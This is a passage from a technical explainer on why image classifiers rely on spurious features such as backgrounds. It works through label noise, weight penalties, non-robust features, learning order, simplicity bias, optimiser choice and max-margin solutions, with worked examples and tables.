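| Both cues wrong | 25 | 3.6% |

Averaging the cross-entropy over these four cases gives 0.277 nats. The next table compares this loss with that of predictors that use only one cue, and shows what happens if the background later agrees with the label in only 10% of images.

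| Predictor | Accuracy, same source | Loss, same source | Accuracy, background reversed | Loss, background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal alone | 75% | 0.562 | 75% | 0.562 |
| Background alone | 90% | 0.325 | 10% | 2.083 |
| Both | 90% | 0.277 | 10% | 1.695 |

A predictor that uses both cues gives the same answers as one that uses only the background. The animal's appearance changes only the predictor's confidence, which is higher when the cues agree and lower when they don't. After the reversal, the predictor that was best on the training source has about three times the loss of the one that ignores the background.

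The source does not have to change that much before using the background makes predictions worse. The predictor that uses both cues has a lower loss than the animal-only predictor as long as the background agrees with the label in more than about 74% of later images, and a higher accuracy as long as it agrees in more than 75%.

The background has so much influence here because the animal is hard to make out. In photographs where the animal's appearance indicates the correct label 99% of the time, a cow-like shape adds $\ln 99$ to the log-odds of "cow", more than twice the weight of the background. The best predictor would still give "cow" a probability of about 92% on sand. A classifier can therefore learn to rely on the background mainly in unclear pictures, and testing it on clear ones would reveal little of this.

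### Labels that follow the background

Every image in Colored MNIST is like the badly photographed cow, because the colour is stronger evidence for the label than the digit's shape is. The shape agrees with the label in only 75% of the training images because some labels are reversed. The colour is matched to the label even when the label is wrong, and agrees with it in 85% of the images. The colour's evidence weight is therefore $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$, compared with $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for the shape.

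The best predictor for the combined training images therefore follows colour when colour and shape disagree. It is right on 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Even a network that learned the training distribution perfectly would fail the test, so a low test score on Colored MNIST is not evidence of poor training. If only 10% of the labels had been reversed, shape would have had the larger weight, $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, and the best predictor would have followed shape instead. It would then have been 90% accurate on the test images too, provided the same share of their labels was reversed.

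Ordinary labelling can have a similar effect if people who cannot make out the animal guess from the background. Their mistakes then correlate with the background, and a network that reproduces those mistakes gets a lower loss.

### Random labelling errors

This reasoning doesn't apply when labelling errors occur at random, regardless of the background. If the shape always identifies the animal and 10% of the labels are wrong, the best prediction is 90% for the animal shown, whether it is on grass or sand. But *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) found that such errors still make a classifier rely more on the background when it has a limited number of training images and enough weights to memorise them.

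Counting the exceptions shows why. In the original 1,000 pictures of cows and camels, a classifier based on shape has nothing to memorise, while one based on the background has to memorise 100 exceptions. If a random quarter of the labels are reversed, the shape-based classifier has to memorise 250 images and the background-based one 300: 75 correctly labelled images on the unusual background and 225 mislabelled ones on the usual background. The advantage of using the shape shrinks from 100 images to 50.

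In general, if the background agrees with the true animal in a share $\gamma$ of $n$ images and a share $r$ of the labels is wrong, the shape saves the classifier from memorising $n(1-\gamma)(1-2r)$ images. Qiao and Low's theorem compares this saving with the size of the weights each feature needs. It covers linear models with more weights than images, in which gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights overall. If $w_{\text{core}}$ and $w_{\text{spur}}$ are the weights that the two classifiers put on their respective features, the one based on the spurious feature has the smaller weights overall, with high probability, when

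$$\|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{spur}}\|^2 \ge n(1-\gamma)(1-2r)\,m,$$

where $m$ is the average cost of memorising an image. A spurious feature that needs smaller weights can therefore win even though it leaves more exceptions. Labelling errors make the condition easier to meet, and more images make it harder. A larger collection can thus help against this effect, although it cannot help when the background belongs in the best predictor.

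Qiao and Low also simulated the effect with 1,000 training examples. The spurious feature agreed with the correct label in 99% of them. The classifier had ten useful inputs and 3,000 irrelevant ones that it could use for memorising. With correct labels, it was almost perfect even on the minority group. As they added labelling errors, its error rate rose much more on the minority group than on the majority. Adding training examples reduced the error rate on both groups.

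On real images, 10% random label noise lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and the training loss weighted all four groups equally. The noise may have made the networks worse at recognizing the object as well as more reliant on the spurious feature, and worst-group accuracy alone cannot separate these effects.

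Qiao and Low suspect that the mechanism matters less in practice than in their theory. Memorisation was less severe on Waterbirds, which they attribute to prior training and augmentation. They also point out that a person's sex may be harder to learn from a photograph than blond hair. If so, the spurious feature in CelebA would not need smaller weights.

### Weight penalties and same-source loss

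A classifier can also learn to use the background because developers discourage large weights. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyzed this for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs and the loss is the squared error. They split each input into a core part $u$, such as a boat, and a spurious part $v$, such as the water around it. The label $y$ is a number that depends only on $u$ and random noise, so using $v$ would not improve the predictions if the model had the right weights for $u$.

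To measure how much a trained model $f_w$ relies on the background, they keep the background of an image, replace its core part with one from an unrelated image, $\tilde u$, and see whether the output still varies with the original label:

$$\mathcal{C} = \operatorname{Cov}\big(f_w(\tilde u, v),\; y\big).$$

$\mathcal{C}$ is positive if a boat's background still raises the score for "boat" when a truck is in front of it, and zero if the model ignores the background.

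The weights minimise the average squared error plus a penalty $\lambda \|w\|^2$, known as ridge regularisation, which amounts to weight decay under gradient descent. The model learns no spurious correlation on average if there is no penalty and there are more images than inputs. With the penalty, $\mathcal{C}$ is close to a formula that depends on the covariance of the inputs (how much they vary, and how they vary together) and on an effective penalty $\tau$, which grows with $\lambda$ and also depends on the amount of data.

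The formula is easy to follow with one number for the object and one for the background. Give both a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\alpha$, and let the label equal the object's number apart from noise. The formula then becomes

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{\alpha^2 \tau}{(1+\tau)^2 - \alpha^2}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.8$, it gives the following values.

| Effective penalty $\tau$ | Weight on object | Weight on background | $\mathcal{C}$ |
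|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The penalty grows with the square of each weight, so two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large one. Training therefore shifts some weight from the object to the background, which can partly substitute for the object. A very strong penalty makes all the weights small, and the influence of the background falls again.

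Two properties of the covariance increase reliance on the background. First, background and object may be closely linked, so that little of the background's variation remains once the object is known ($1 - \alpha^2 = 0.36$ in the example). Second, the background's variation may lie mostly in a few directions, for instance when large areas of the picture turn blue together. A small weight on such a direction has a large effect on the output but adds little to the penalty. Bombari and Mondelli treat this concentration of variation as a measure of how simple the spurious feature is.

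They then prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss on images from the same source lies in a range where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still rising. The proof has three steps:

- As the penalty rises from zero, the test loss first falls, because smaller weights are less sensitive to noise in the training labels. Above some value $\lambda_{\mathcal{L}}$, it only rises.
- If the core inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $\mathcal{C}$ rises with the penalty at least up to some value $\lambda_{\mathcal{C}}$.
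- With enough images for the number of inputs, $\lambda_{\mathcal{C}}$ is at least as large as $\lambda_{\mathcal{L}}$. The best penalty cannot exceed $\lambda_{\mathcal{L}}$, so it falls where $\mathcal{C}$ is still rising.

If these conditions hold, a developer who chooses the weight penalty by validation loss will choose one that makes the classifier rely partly on the background. A weaker penalty would reduce this reliance but raise the validation loss. The reliance causes errors when objects and backgrounds occur independently. If outputs and labels have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error on such images is at least $2 - 2\sqrt{1-\mathcal{C}^2}$, or 0.4 for a $\mathcal{C}$ of 0.6.

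Bombari and Mondelli note that standard datasets have many more images than values per image. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 images of about 3,000 values each. But their theorem also requires the data to vary substantially in every direction. For CIFAR-10, the smallest variance in any direction would have to be at least about a quarter of the average, which is unlikely because neighbouring pixels are so similar. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover raw photographs, and the case for applying it to them depends on the experiments.

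In one experiment, linear models learned to separate the boats and trucks of CIFAR-10 from 10,000 pictures, with a fixed penalty. Before training, the background's variation was spread more evenly over all directions, to different degrees. The less evenly it was spread, the more the models relied on the background and the lower their test loss was. The background helped the models classify new pictures from CIFAR-10 because boats there still tend to be surrounded by blue.

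Their neural networks differed from linear regression in one important way. Two-layer networks with more weights than necessary relied on the spurious feature even with almost no penalty, both on the boats and trucks and on a two-digit version of Colored MNIST. To explain this, Bombari and Mondelli analysed a simpler model with a very wide first layer of random, fixed weights and a trained second layer. They proved that its predictions approach those of linear regression with the penalty

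$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d\,\tilde\mu^2}{n\,\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d\,\lambda}{p\,\mu_1^2}.$$

Here $2d$ is the number of inputs, $n$ the number of images and $p$ the number of trained weights. The constants $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the function that each unit in the first layer applies. The first term remains when $\lambda$ is zero, so the wide model behaves as if it were penalized even when no penalty is added. With 800 inputs and 2,000 training examples, the common tanh function gave a hidden penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious feature, while a nearly linear function gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance. The proof does not cover networks that also train their first layer, though the two-layer networks in the experiments behaved similarly.

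### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Developers can see a pattern like a blue background. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that training also picks up patterns too faint for people to notice, because these lower the loss too. They proposed this to explain adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier gets wrong after changes too small for people to see.

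Their definitions treat a feature as any function $f(x)$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robust if it remains useful after the worst small change $\delta$ that an adversary could make to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature.

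To test whether non-robust features predict the labels of new pictures, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked mislabelled. They might alter a picture of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then label it "cat". They trained a new network on such pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with their true labels. In one version they chose each new label at random. In the other they gave all pictures of a class the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog.

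| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the network in the last row had learned visible shapes from its training pictures, it would have called a test dog a cat and been wrong nearly every time. It could score 43.7% only by learning something in the tiny alterations that also occurs in ordinary pictures of the correct class.

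Goh (2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*) showed that the version with random labels is harder to interpret, because the alterations can add faint traces of visible features. With random labels, a linear model limited to ten provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing. When each class had a fixed wrong label, the same method scored 6.81%, so Goh found no sign that visible features explained the result for that version.

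In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed alterations that fooled one network but not others trained on the same task. His alterations carried over to a freshly trained network in at most 1.7% of cases, while standard ones carried over in 52.1% or 82.5%, depending on how he limited their size. When he used his alterations to repeat the experiment with fixed wrong labels, accuracy on the true labels fell below 3%. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network and contain no pattern that helps with new pictures.

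Nakkiran also showed that labelling errors can create this kind of fragility. He trained a network to distinguish all-black from all-white images, with slight noise added to the pixels and 10% of the training labels wrong. After one pass through the data, the network had learned a robust solution. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, changing each pixel by 0.01 was enough to reverse its classification of almost every test image.

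*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that such quirks exist and says the original work was never meant to exclude them. The original claim was that fixing the quirks would not be enough, because other adversarial examples rely on patterns that do predict the label. The paper also answers a comment by Eric Wallace, who suggested that the second network was in effect copying the first. It agrees that the second network learns the same features, but argues that copying could produce good test results only if those features were useful. For example, if the first network called green pictures frogs, a second network trained on its answers would learn to associate green with frogs. It would then do better than chance on real frogs, because many of them do appear on green.

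Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that the usefulness of these patterns depends on the type of training. They made a version of Tiny-ImageNet containing only the non-robust features of a supervised classifier. Supervised training on it retained 64.5% of the accuracy obtained with the original pictures. They also trained a diffusion model on the same version, which learns to remove noise from pictures without using labels, and fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal features. This retained only 14.1%. For robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a way of training. The comparison probably favours supervised training, since the non-robust features came from a supervised network, but it does not contradict the claim that the supervised loss rewards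 using them.

A pattern that people cannot see is not necessarily spurious. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes artefacts of a dataset from small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with visible features of the object. A fine texture in an animal's fur could be the second kind. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would categorise things by such patterns if they could recognise them. The relabelling experiment does not show whether the patterns would still work with a different camera or file format, because its test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures.

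### When the object settles the label

None of this explains why a network relies on the background when the object is clear, the labels are correct and the loss contains no penalty on the weights. In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label, so the background adds no information. Yet the ordinary network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on it did far worse on its worst group than on average.

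## Which patterns a network learns first

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, and a feature that is large or easy to use changes the weights long before a subtler one does. This helps explain why a network trained on Waterbirds relies on the background even though the bird alone determines the label. A classifier with only two weights shows most of the mechanism.

### The first step from zero weights

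Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel. Suppose the animal's shape gives a core feature $x_c$ that equals $y$ in every image. The background gives a spurious feature $x_b$, which is $+B$ for grass and $-B$ for sand, and its sign agrees with the label with probability $p$. The classifier computes a score

$$h = w_c x_c + w_b x_b$$

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. If the score is the log-odds of "cow", the cross-entropy for one image is $\ln(1 + e^{-yh})$, and gradient descent pushes each weight $w$ in proportion to

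$$\text{average over the images of } (1-P)\,y\,x,$$

where $x$ is the feature that the weight multiplies and $P$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label.

When both weights are zero, $P$ is one half for every image. The push on $w_c$ is then $\tfrac12$, because $y x_c = 1$ everywhere. On $w_b$, the majority images push up and the minority images push down:

$$\tfrac12\big[pB - (1-p)B\big] = \tfrac12(2p-1)B.$$

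The ratio of the shape's push to the background's is therefore 1 to $(2p-1)B$, or 1 to 8 when $p = 0.9$ and $B = 10$. The background gets the larger push even though it predicts the correct label in only 90% of the images, while the shape does so in all of them.

The effect on the score is even larger because the classifier multiplies $w_b$ by $B$ again. After one step of size 0.01, $w_c$ is 0.005 and $w_b$ is 0.04. A cow on grass then scores $0.005 + 0.4 = 0.405$, and a cow on sand scores $0.005 - 0.4 = -0.395$, so the classifier labels the cow on sand a camel because of its background.

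A feature can be large in this sense without being vivid. A hundred background pixels of size 1 that always change together affect the score after the first step as much as one feature of size 10. Grass and sky have this advantage over a small detail of an animal because they fill large areas of a photograph.

In this example the classifier starts by getting the minority images wrong whenever $(2p-1)B^2$ is greater than 1. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proved a result of the same form for very wide networks. They write $\alpha$ for the majority's share of the images, and $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ for the strengths of the spurious and core features. If

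$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

there is a period at the start of training when the expected loss is below $\ln 2$ on majority images and above it on minority images. Since $\ln 2$ is the loss from tossing a coin, the network does worse than chance on the minority during this period. On Waterbirds, where $\alpha$ is 0.95, the background would have to be only about 11% stronger than the bird. But the theorem treats the strengths as unknown quantities, so it does not give developers a way to check the condition before training.

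Fazla and Hashemi also observed the order of learning directly. While training a ResNet50 on Waterbirds, they regularly recorded its average output for whole pictures of landbirds on land, for the birds alone and for the backgrounds alone. The output for the backgrounds settled much faster than the output for the birds. They made this comparison only for the largest of the four groups. A bird without a background is also unlike anything in the training set, which may have weakened the network's response to it.

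### Why later steps leave the mistake in place

The classifier gets every minority image wrong, and these images push the background weight down while majority images push it up. Each group's push is proportional to its share of the images times $1-P$, where $P$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct label. Once the classifier predicts from the background with 90% confidence, $P$ is 0.9 on majority images and 0.1 on minority images. The majority's push is then proportional to $0.9 \times 0.1$ and the minority's to $0.1 \times 0.9$. These are equal, so the background weight stops growing but does not shrink. From then on the classifier improves mainly by increasing the weight on shape.

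That takes much longer. With the same $p$ and $B$ and steps of size 0.001, the background contributes about 2.0 to the score after roughly 200 steps, while the shape contributes about 0.05. The two contributions become equal, at about 1.4 each, only after some 10,000 steps. Until then, the classifier labels every cow on sand a camel. Afterwards, the background's contribution falls slowly and levels off at $\tfrac12\ln 9 \approx 1.1$.

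Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, call this effect statistical skew. To study why classifiers rely on spurious features even in tasks that should be easy, they designed tasks that rule out the more obvious explanations. The core feature fully determines the label and has the same distribution in training and testing. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and is independent of the core feature within each class.

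They solved the two-weight example exactly for $B = 1$. To do so they used the exponential loss $e^{-yh}$, whose gradient fades for confidently correct images much as that of cross-entropy does. If $t$ is the training time (the number of steps times the step size), then

$$w_c = \tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2pt) + \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big],$$
$$w_b = \tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2pt) - \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big].$$

For $p = 0.9$ these formulas give the following weights.

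| Training time $t$ | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Background weight as a share of shape weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 70% |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 46% |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 8% |

The background weight never falls, but the shape weight grows with the logarithm of the training time, so the ratio of background weight to shape weight shrinks. Reducing that ratio from 17% to 8% requires training for a thousand times as long.

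In this version the classifier labels every training image correctly from the start, because the background is no larger than the shape. The leftover weight would still cause errors if the background were stronger in later images. At $t = 10$, a misleading background would reverse the answer if it were a little over twice as strong as in training. At $t = 1{,}000$, it would have to be almost six times as strong.

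Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the same slow decline, at a rate of $1/\ln t$, occurs in all their easy tasks when the core features of the majority and minority images have the same distribution. Their upper bound on the relative influence of the background is proportional to

$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}.$$

It is zero when the background is unrelated to the label ($p = 0.5$), and about twice as large for $p = 0.99$ as for $p = 0.9$. The classifier in these tasks would stop relying on the background if training continued indefinitely, but real training ends long before that.

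They suggest weight decay as a remedy because it brings the weights to their final direction much sooner. In the two-weight example, it helps only partly. With a decay strength of 0.0001, the background weight still settles at about 14% of the shape weight, and stronger decay makes that percentage higher.

### Copying the majority images

In a real network, statistical skew is hard to separate from other causes. Nagarajan and colleagues describe another cause, geometric skew, which arises because a network needs larger weights to fit more distinct images. They isolated statistical skew by copying images in the majority group, which makes the group larger without adding anything new to fit.

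One experiment used 30,000 handwritten digits, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. Each image had an extra colour channel that was either entirely on or entirely off. The control set included every digit twice, once with the channel matching its class and once with the channel contradicting it, so the channel gave no information about the label. A second set contained the same 30,000 mismatched images, but the matching images were copied until there were 300,000 of them.

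They trained fully connected networks on both sets. When they changed the brightness of the extra channel or its relation to the label, the networks trained on the copied images lost more accuracy. Both sets contained the same digits with the same two channel settings, so only the frequencies can explain the difference.

A repeat of the test used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet, with coloured lines in ten configurations, one for each class. The control set combined each of 5,000 pictures with all ten configurations. In the skewed set, 410,000 images had the line that matched their class and 45,000 had a different one. Again, the network trained on the skewed set was less robust.

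However, the control network was not completely robust to changes in the lines either, even though the lines in its training images were unrelated to the labels. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect the cause is how neural networks learn features, which their theory of linear classifiers does not cover.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

A network may learn a feature early because of the feature's size, or because the feature is simple enough for even a linear rule to use. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use simple features before harder ones, or instead of them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) describes two lines of research on it. In one, researchers argue that the bias helps networks find real patterns before they memorise individual images, which makes them more accurate on new images from the same source. In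 the other, researchers argue that it leads networks to learn shortcuts.

A well-known demonstration of the harm is *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, which Shah and others published in 2020. They joined handwritten digits from MNIST to photographs from CIFAR-10, so that either half was enough to identify the class. Networks trained on these pictures relied on the digit and ignored the photograph.

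In 2021, Pezeshki and others analysed gradient starvation, a mechanism that could produce this result. Once one feature fits the training images, the cross-entropy gradient becomes so small that the network learns little about other features. In the two-weight classifier, for example, if the background agrees with the label in every image and its size stays at 10, the background's weight always receives updates 10 times as large as the other weight's, and the background contributes 100 times as much to the score.

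When the classifier reaches 99% confidence, its score for a cow is $\ln 99 \approx 4.60$, and the shape contributes only about 0.05 of that. The factor $1-P$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so each image now changes the weights a fiftieth as much as at the start. Removing the background lowers the probability of the correct label to about 51%, and swapping grass for sand lowers it to about 1%. The same classifier could also have reached 99% if it had been trained on shape alone.

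The joined pictures of Shah and others had no minority group, since the digit always matched the label. In Waterbirds, about 5% of the training images show a bird against the background typical of the other class. These images produce large gradients for as long as the network misclassifies them, which pushes it to use the bird or whatever else distinguishes them. Results on joined pictures therefore probably exaggerate how completely a network ignores the core feature when the training data contains exceptions to the spurious pattern.

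A network whose answers ignore the photograph might still represent it in its inner layers. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tested how well information about CIFAR images could be read from the middle layers of networks. The networks were trained in successive rounds, with a method meant to make them learn more varied features. Substantially less of this information could be read from networks from early rounds than from those from late rounds. So at least in that experiment, training affected how much of the information the inner layers contained, as well as how the final layer used it.

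### A cost in bits

"Simple" needs a definition that does not depend on which features a network turns out to use. Marty and colleagues take theirs from data compression. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the same $N$ images, and the sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can describe a prediction rule and then send the corrections needed where the rule is uncertain or wrong. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every rule, the expected total cost of a rule $r$ is

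$$J(r) = L(r) + N \cdot D(r).$$

$L(r)$ is the length of the rule's description, and $D(r)$ is its excess error per image, measured as the number of bits by which its cross-entropy exceeds that of the best possible predictor. The total includes the description length once and the excess error once for every image. Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network behaves approximately like the rule with the lowest total.

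Suppose a background rule takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess error of 0.4 bits per image, and a shape rule takes 1,100 bits and has an excess error of 0.1. The totals are equal when

$$100 + 0.4N = 1{,}100 + 0.1N,$$

which gives $N = 1{,}000/0.3 \approx 3{,}333$ images. With fewer images the background rule is cheaper, and with more the shape rule is. In a very small collection it can be cheaper still to list the labels one by one, at one bit each. Marty and colleagues regard memorisation as a rational choice in that case.

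The same calculation shows why a stronger correlation is harder to overcome. If the background agrees with the label 90% of the time, a rule that follows the background has a cross-entropy of about 0.47 bits (0.325 nats) per image. A shape rule that makes no errors but takes 1,000 more bits to describe gives a shorter total description of the rule and labels after about 2,100 images. If the background agrees with the label 99% of the time, the background rule's cross-entropy is only 0.08 bits per image, and the shape rule needs about 12,400 images to give the shorter description.

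More data does not help indefinitely. Some images contain subtle signs of where they came from, and a network that can identify the source may predict the label better than it could from the object alone. Suppose a rule that uses such signs takes 9,100 bits to describe and has an excess error of 0.02 bits per image.

| Images | Background rule | Shape rule | Rule that also identifies the source |
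|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **500** | 1,200 | 9,120 |
| 10,000 | 4,100 | **2,100** | 9,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 400,100 | 101,100 | **29,100** |

The shape rule gives the shortest total description between about 3,333 and 100,000 images, limits that Marty and colleagues call $N_{\min}$ and $N_{\max}$. Below $N_{\min}$, there is too little data to justify the longer description of the robust shape rule. Above $N_{\max}$, there is enough to justify a complicated rule that works better on images from the training source but may fail on images from other sources.

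The upper limit exists only if the source adds information about the label beyond what the object shows, as a hospital's marks can when an X-ray is unclear. In Waterbirds, no rule could be more accurate than one that identifies the bird perfectly. The account also has much in common with Qiao and Low's theorem on memorisation, in which the penalty for using a shortcut likewise grows with the number of images that contradict it.

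### Digits, colours and watermarks

To test these predictions, Marty and colleagues made a version of Colored MNIST with a larger set of 280,000 handwritten digits. The task was still to separate low digits from high ones. Each image belonged to one of two environments. Red marked low digits and green marked high ones in one environment, and the colours were swapped in the other. In one experiment, 75% of the images came from one environment and 25% from the other. A network that used only colour could therefore classify 75% of the images correctly, while one that used the digit's shape could classify all of them correctly.

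In another experiment the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers reversed 15% of the labels, so a network that read every digit correctly could reach only 85% accuracy. They also added a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels down the image's right edge. Each environment had its own set of 50 patterns. A network that memorised all 100 could tell which environment an image came from, and then use the colour to predict every label, including the reversed ones.

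They then estimated the description length of each rule, which nobody can calculate directly for a neural network. They trained networks on larger and larger sets of data in which only the relevant feature predicted the label. For each size, they measured the loss on images the network had not yet seen, then added up how far these losses exceeded the final loss. A rule is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples.

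Researchers trained small fully connected networks on the complete images, using training sets of many sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. Without watermarks, networks relied on colour when they had few training images and on the digit when they had many. When the images had watermarks, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate training set sizes, and networks with more data used the watermarks instead.

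The sizes at which networks switched agreed well with the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976 across all the settings that Marty and colleagues tried. Networks switched to the digit sooner when the colour was less reliable, and to the watermarks sooner when the digits were less reliable. A larger set of watermarks delayed the switch to watermarks. Real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts that they drop one feature entirely when they adopt another.

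The agreement is less surprising given that the description lengths come from training the same kind of network on each feature separately. The experiment shows that which feature a network relies on when several are available follows from how quickly it learns each one alone. It does not explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. The features were artificial and cleanly separated. The networks had only two hidden layers, because the method requires training a new network for every point on the curve. The researchers acknowledge that real features overlap and that a network may blend several of them.

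The compression account concerns the number of different images, while statistical skew concerns the length of training and the proportions of the groups. Doubling a collection while keeping 90% of the cows on grass does not change the gradient of the average loss, so the first step is the same with 1,000 images as with a million. More images can only help later in training, by making it harder to fit the exceptions one at a time.

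### SGD and Muon

The order of learning also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient as it is. Muon, a newer optimiser that became popular for training language models quickly, evens it out first. The gradient for one layer is a matrix $G$, which can be written as

$$G = U S V^{\top}.$$

$U$ and $V$ contain separate directions of change, and $S$ contains their strengths, called singular values. Muon is designed to replace every non-zero strength with 1, so the weights change by about the same amount in each direction.

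*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyzes how networks with several purely linear layers learn patterns under different optimizers. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns patterns one after another, and the time it needs for each is inversely proportional to the pattern's strength $s$, so it learns a pattern of strength 9 in about a ninth of the time it needs for one of strength 1. Under a simplified Muon, the learned strength of each pattern after time $t$ is $\min(t^2, s)$. The patterns of strength 1 and 9 therefore grow equally until $t = 1$, when the weaker one is fully learned, and the stronger one is fully learned at $t = 3$.

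This suggests that Muon should resist shortcuts better, since the network would no longer learn a strong background first. According to Dragutinović and colleagues, earlier papers, including one by Vasudeva and others, argued that SGD's simplicity bias makes it rely on spurious features more than Muon or Adam, another common optimiser, does.

Dragutinović and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits by adding one bright pixel to each training image, at a position that depended on the digit's class. The pixel's position and the digit's shape therefore each predicted the label perfectly during training. The researchers trained a small convolutional network with each optimiser for ten passes through the data, then tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in another class's position.

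At the standard brightness, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam on digits without the pixel. When digit and pixel disagreed, the final SGD network followed the digit more often, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon overtook SGD.

They attribute this to SGD concentrating on whichever feature is stronger. If the pixel is faint, the digit is the stronger feature, and Muon does harm by learning the pixel at the same time. If the pixel is bright, SGD concentrates on the pixel, and Muon helps by learning the digit as well. The pixel's brightness plays much the same role as $B$ in the two-weight classifier. But Muon would not help that classifier, because the classifier's gradient is a single row with one singular value. Muon would rescale both pushes by the same factor, leaving their ratio at 1 to 8. It can even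 out two features only if they lie in different directions of a layer's gradient.

The result is a good counterexample to the claim that Muon always resists shortcuts better, but it is weak evidence about which optimiser to choose. The network was small, its starting weights were small enough to favour learning in sequence, and the pixel never indicated the wrong class during training. Dragutinović and colleagues also compared the optimisers when accuracy without the pixel was highest, a point that a developer could not identify if every validation image contained the pixel. Marty and colleagues trained only with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so their networks might have switched features at different collection sizes under SGD or Muon.

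## How networks memorise the exceptions instead of learning the object

With enough training, the two-weight classifier comes to rely mostly on the animal's shape, but real networks often don't. The ordinary Waterbirds network fitted every training image but still did poorly on its worst group, even though it could have driven the training loss to zero using the bird alone. The order of learning explains why such a network starts with the background, but not why it still relies on the background after fitting the exceptions.

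The two-weight classifier leaves out the details that set one photograph apart from all others. A photograph of a cow on sand also contains a particular cloud, ripples in the sand and camera noise. A network with enough weights can use these details to classify that one photograph correctly, just as networks can fit random labels. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, and several groups of researchers have proposed that this is why shortcuts can survive at zero training loss. Using the background for most images and individual details for the few exceptions can take smaller weights in total than using the object for every image.

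### The largest-margin solution

A linear classifier computes the score $h = w \cdot x$, with labels $y = \pm 1$ as before. The margin of an image is $yh$, which is positive if the answer is correct and grows with the classifier's confidence. Once all the margins are positive, doubling every weight doubles every margin and lowers the cross-entropy. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the weights keep growing, but their sizes relative to each other settle, so $w$ approaches a fixed direction.

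The images with the smallest margins determine that direction, because the cross-entropy of an image with a large margin $m$ is close to $e^{-m}$. Compare two sets of weights of the same overall size. The first gives two images margins of 1 and 3, and the second gives both a margin of 1.5. The first set has a slightly lower total loss, 0.36 nats compared with 0.40. But if all the weights grow tenfold, the first set's margins become 10 and 30, the second set's both become 15, and the first set's loss is about 74 times the second's.

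In 2018, Soudry and others proved what this example suggests. If some linear classifier gets every training image right, gradient descent moves towards the direction in which the smallest margin is as large as possible. The same direction solves another problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every image a margin of at least 1:

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

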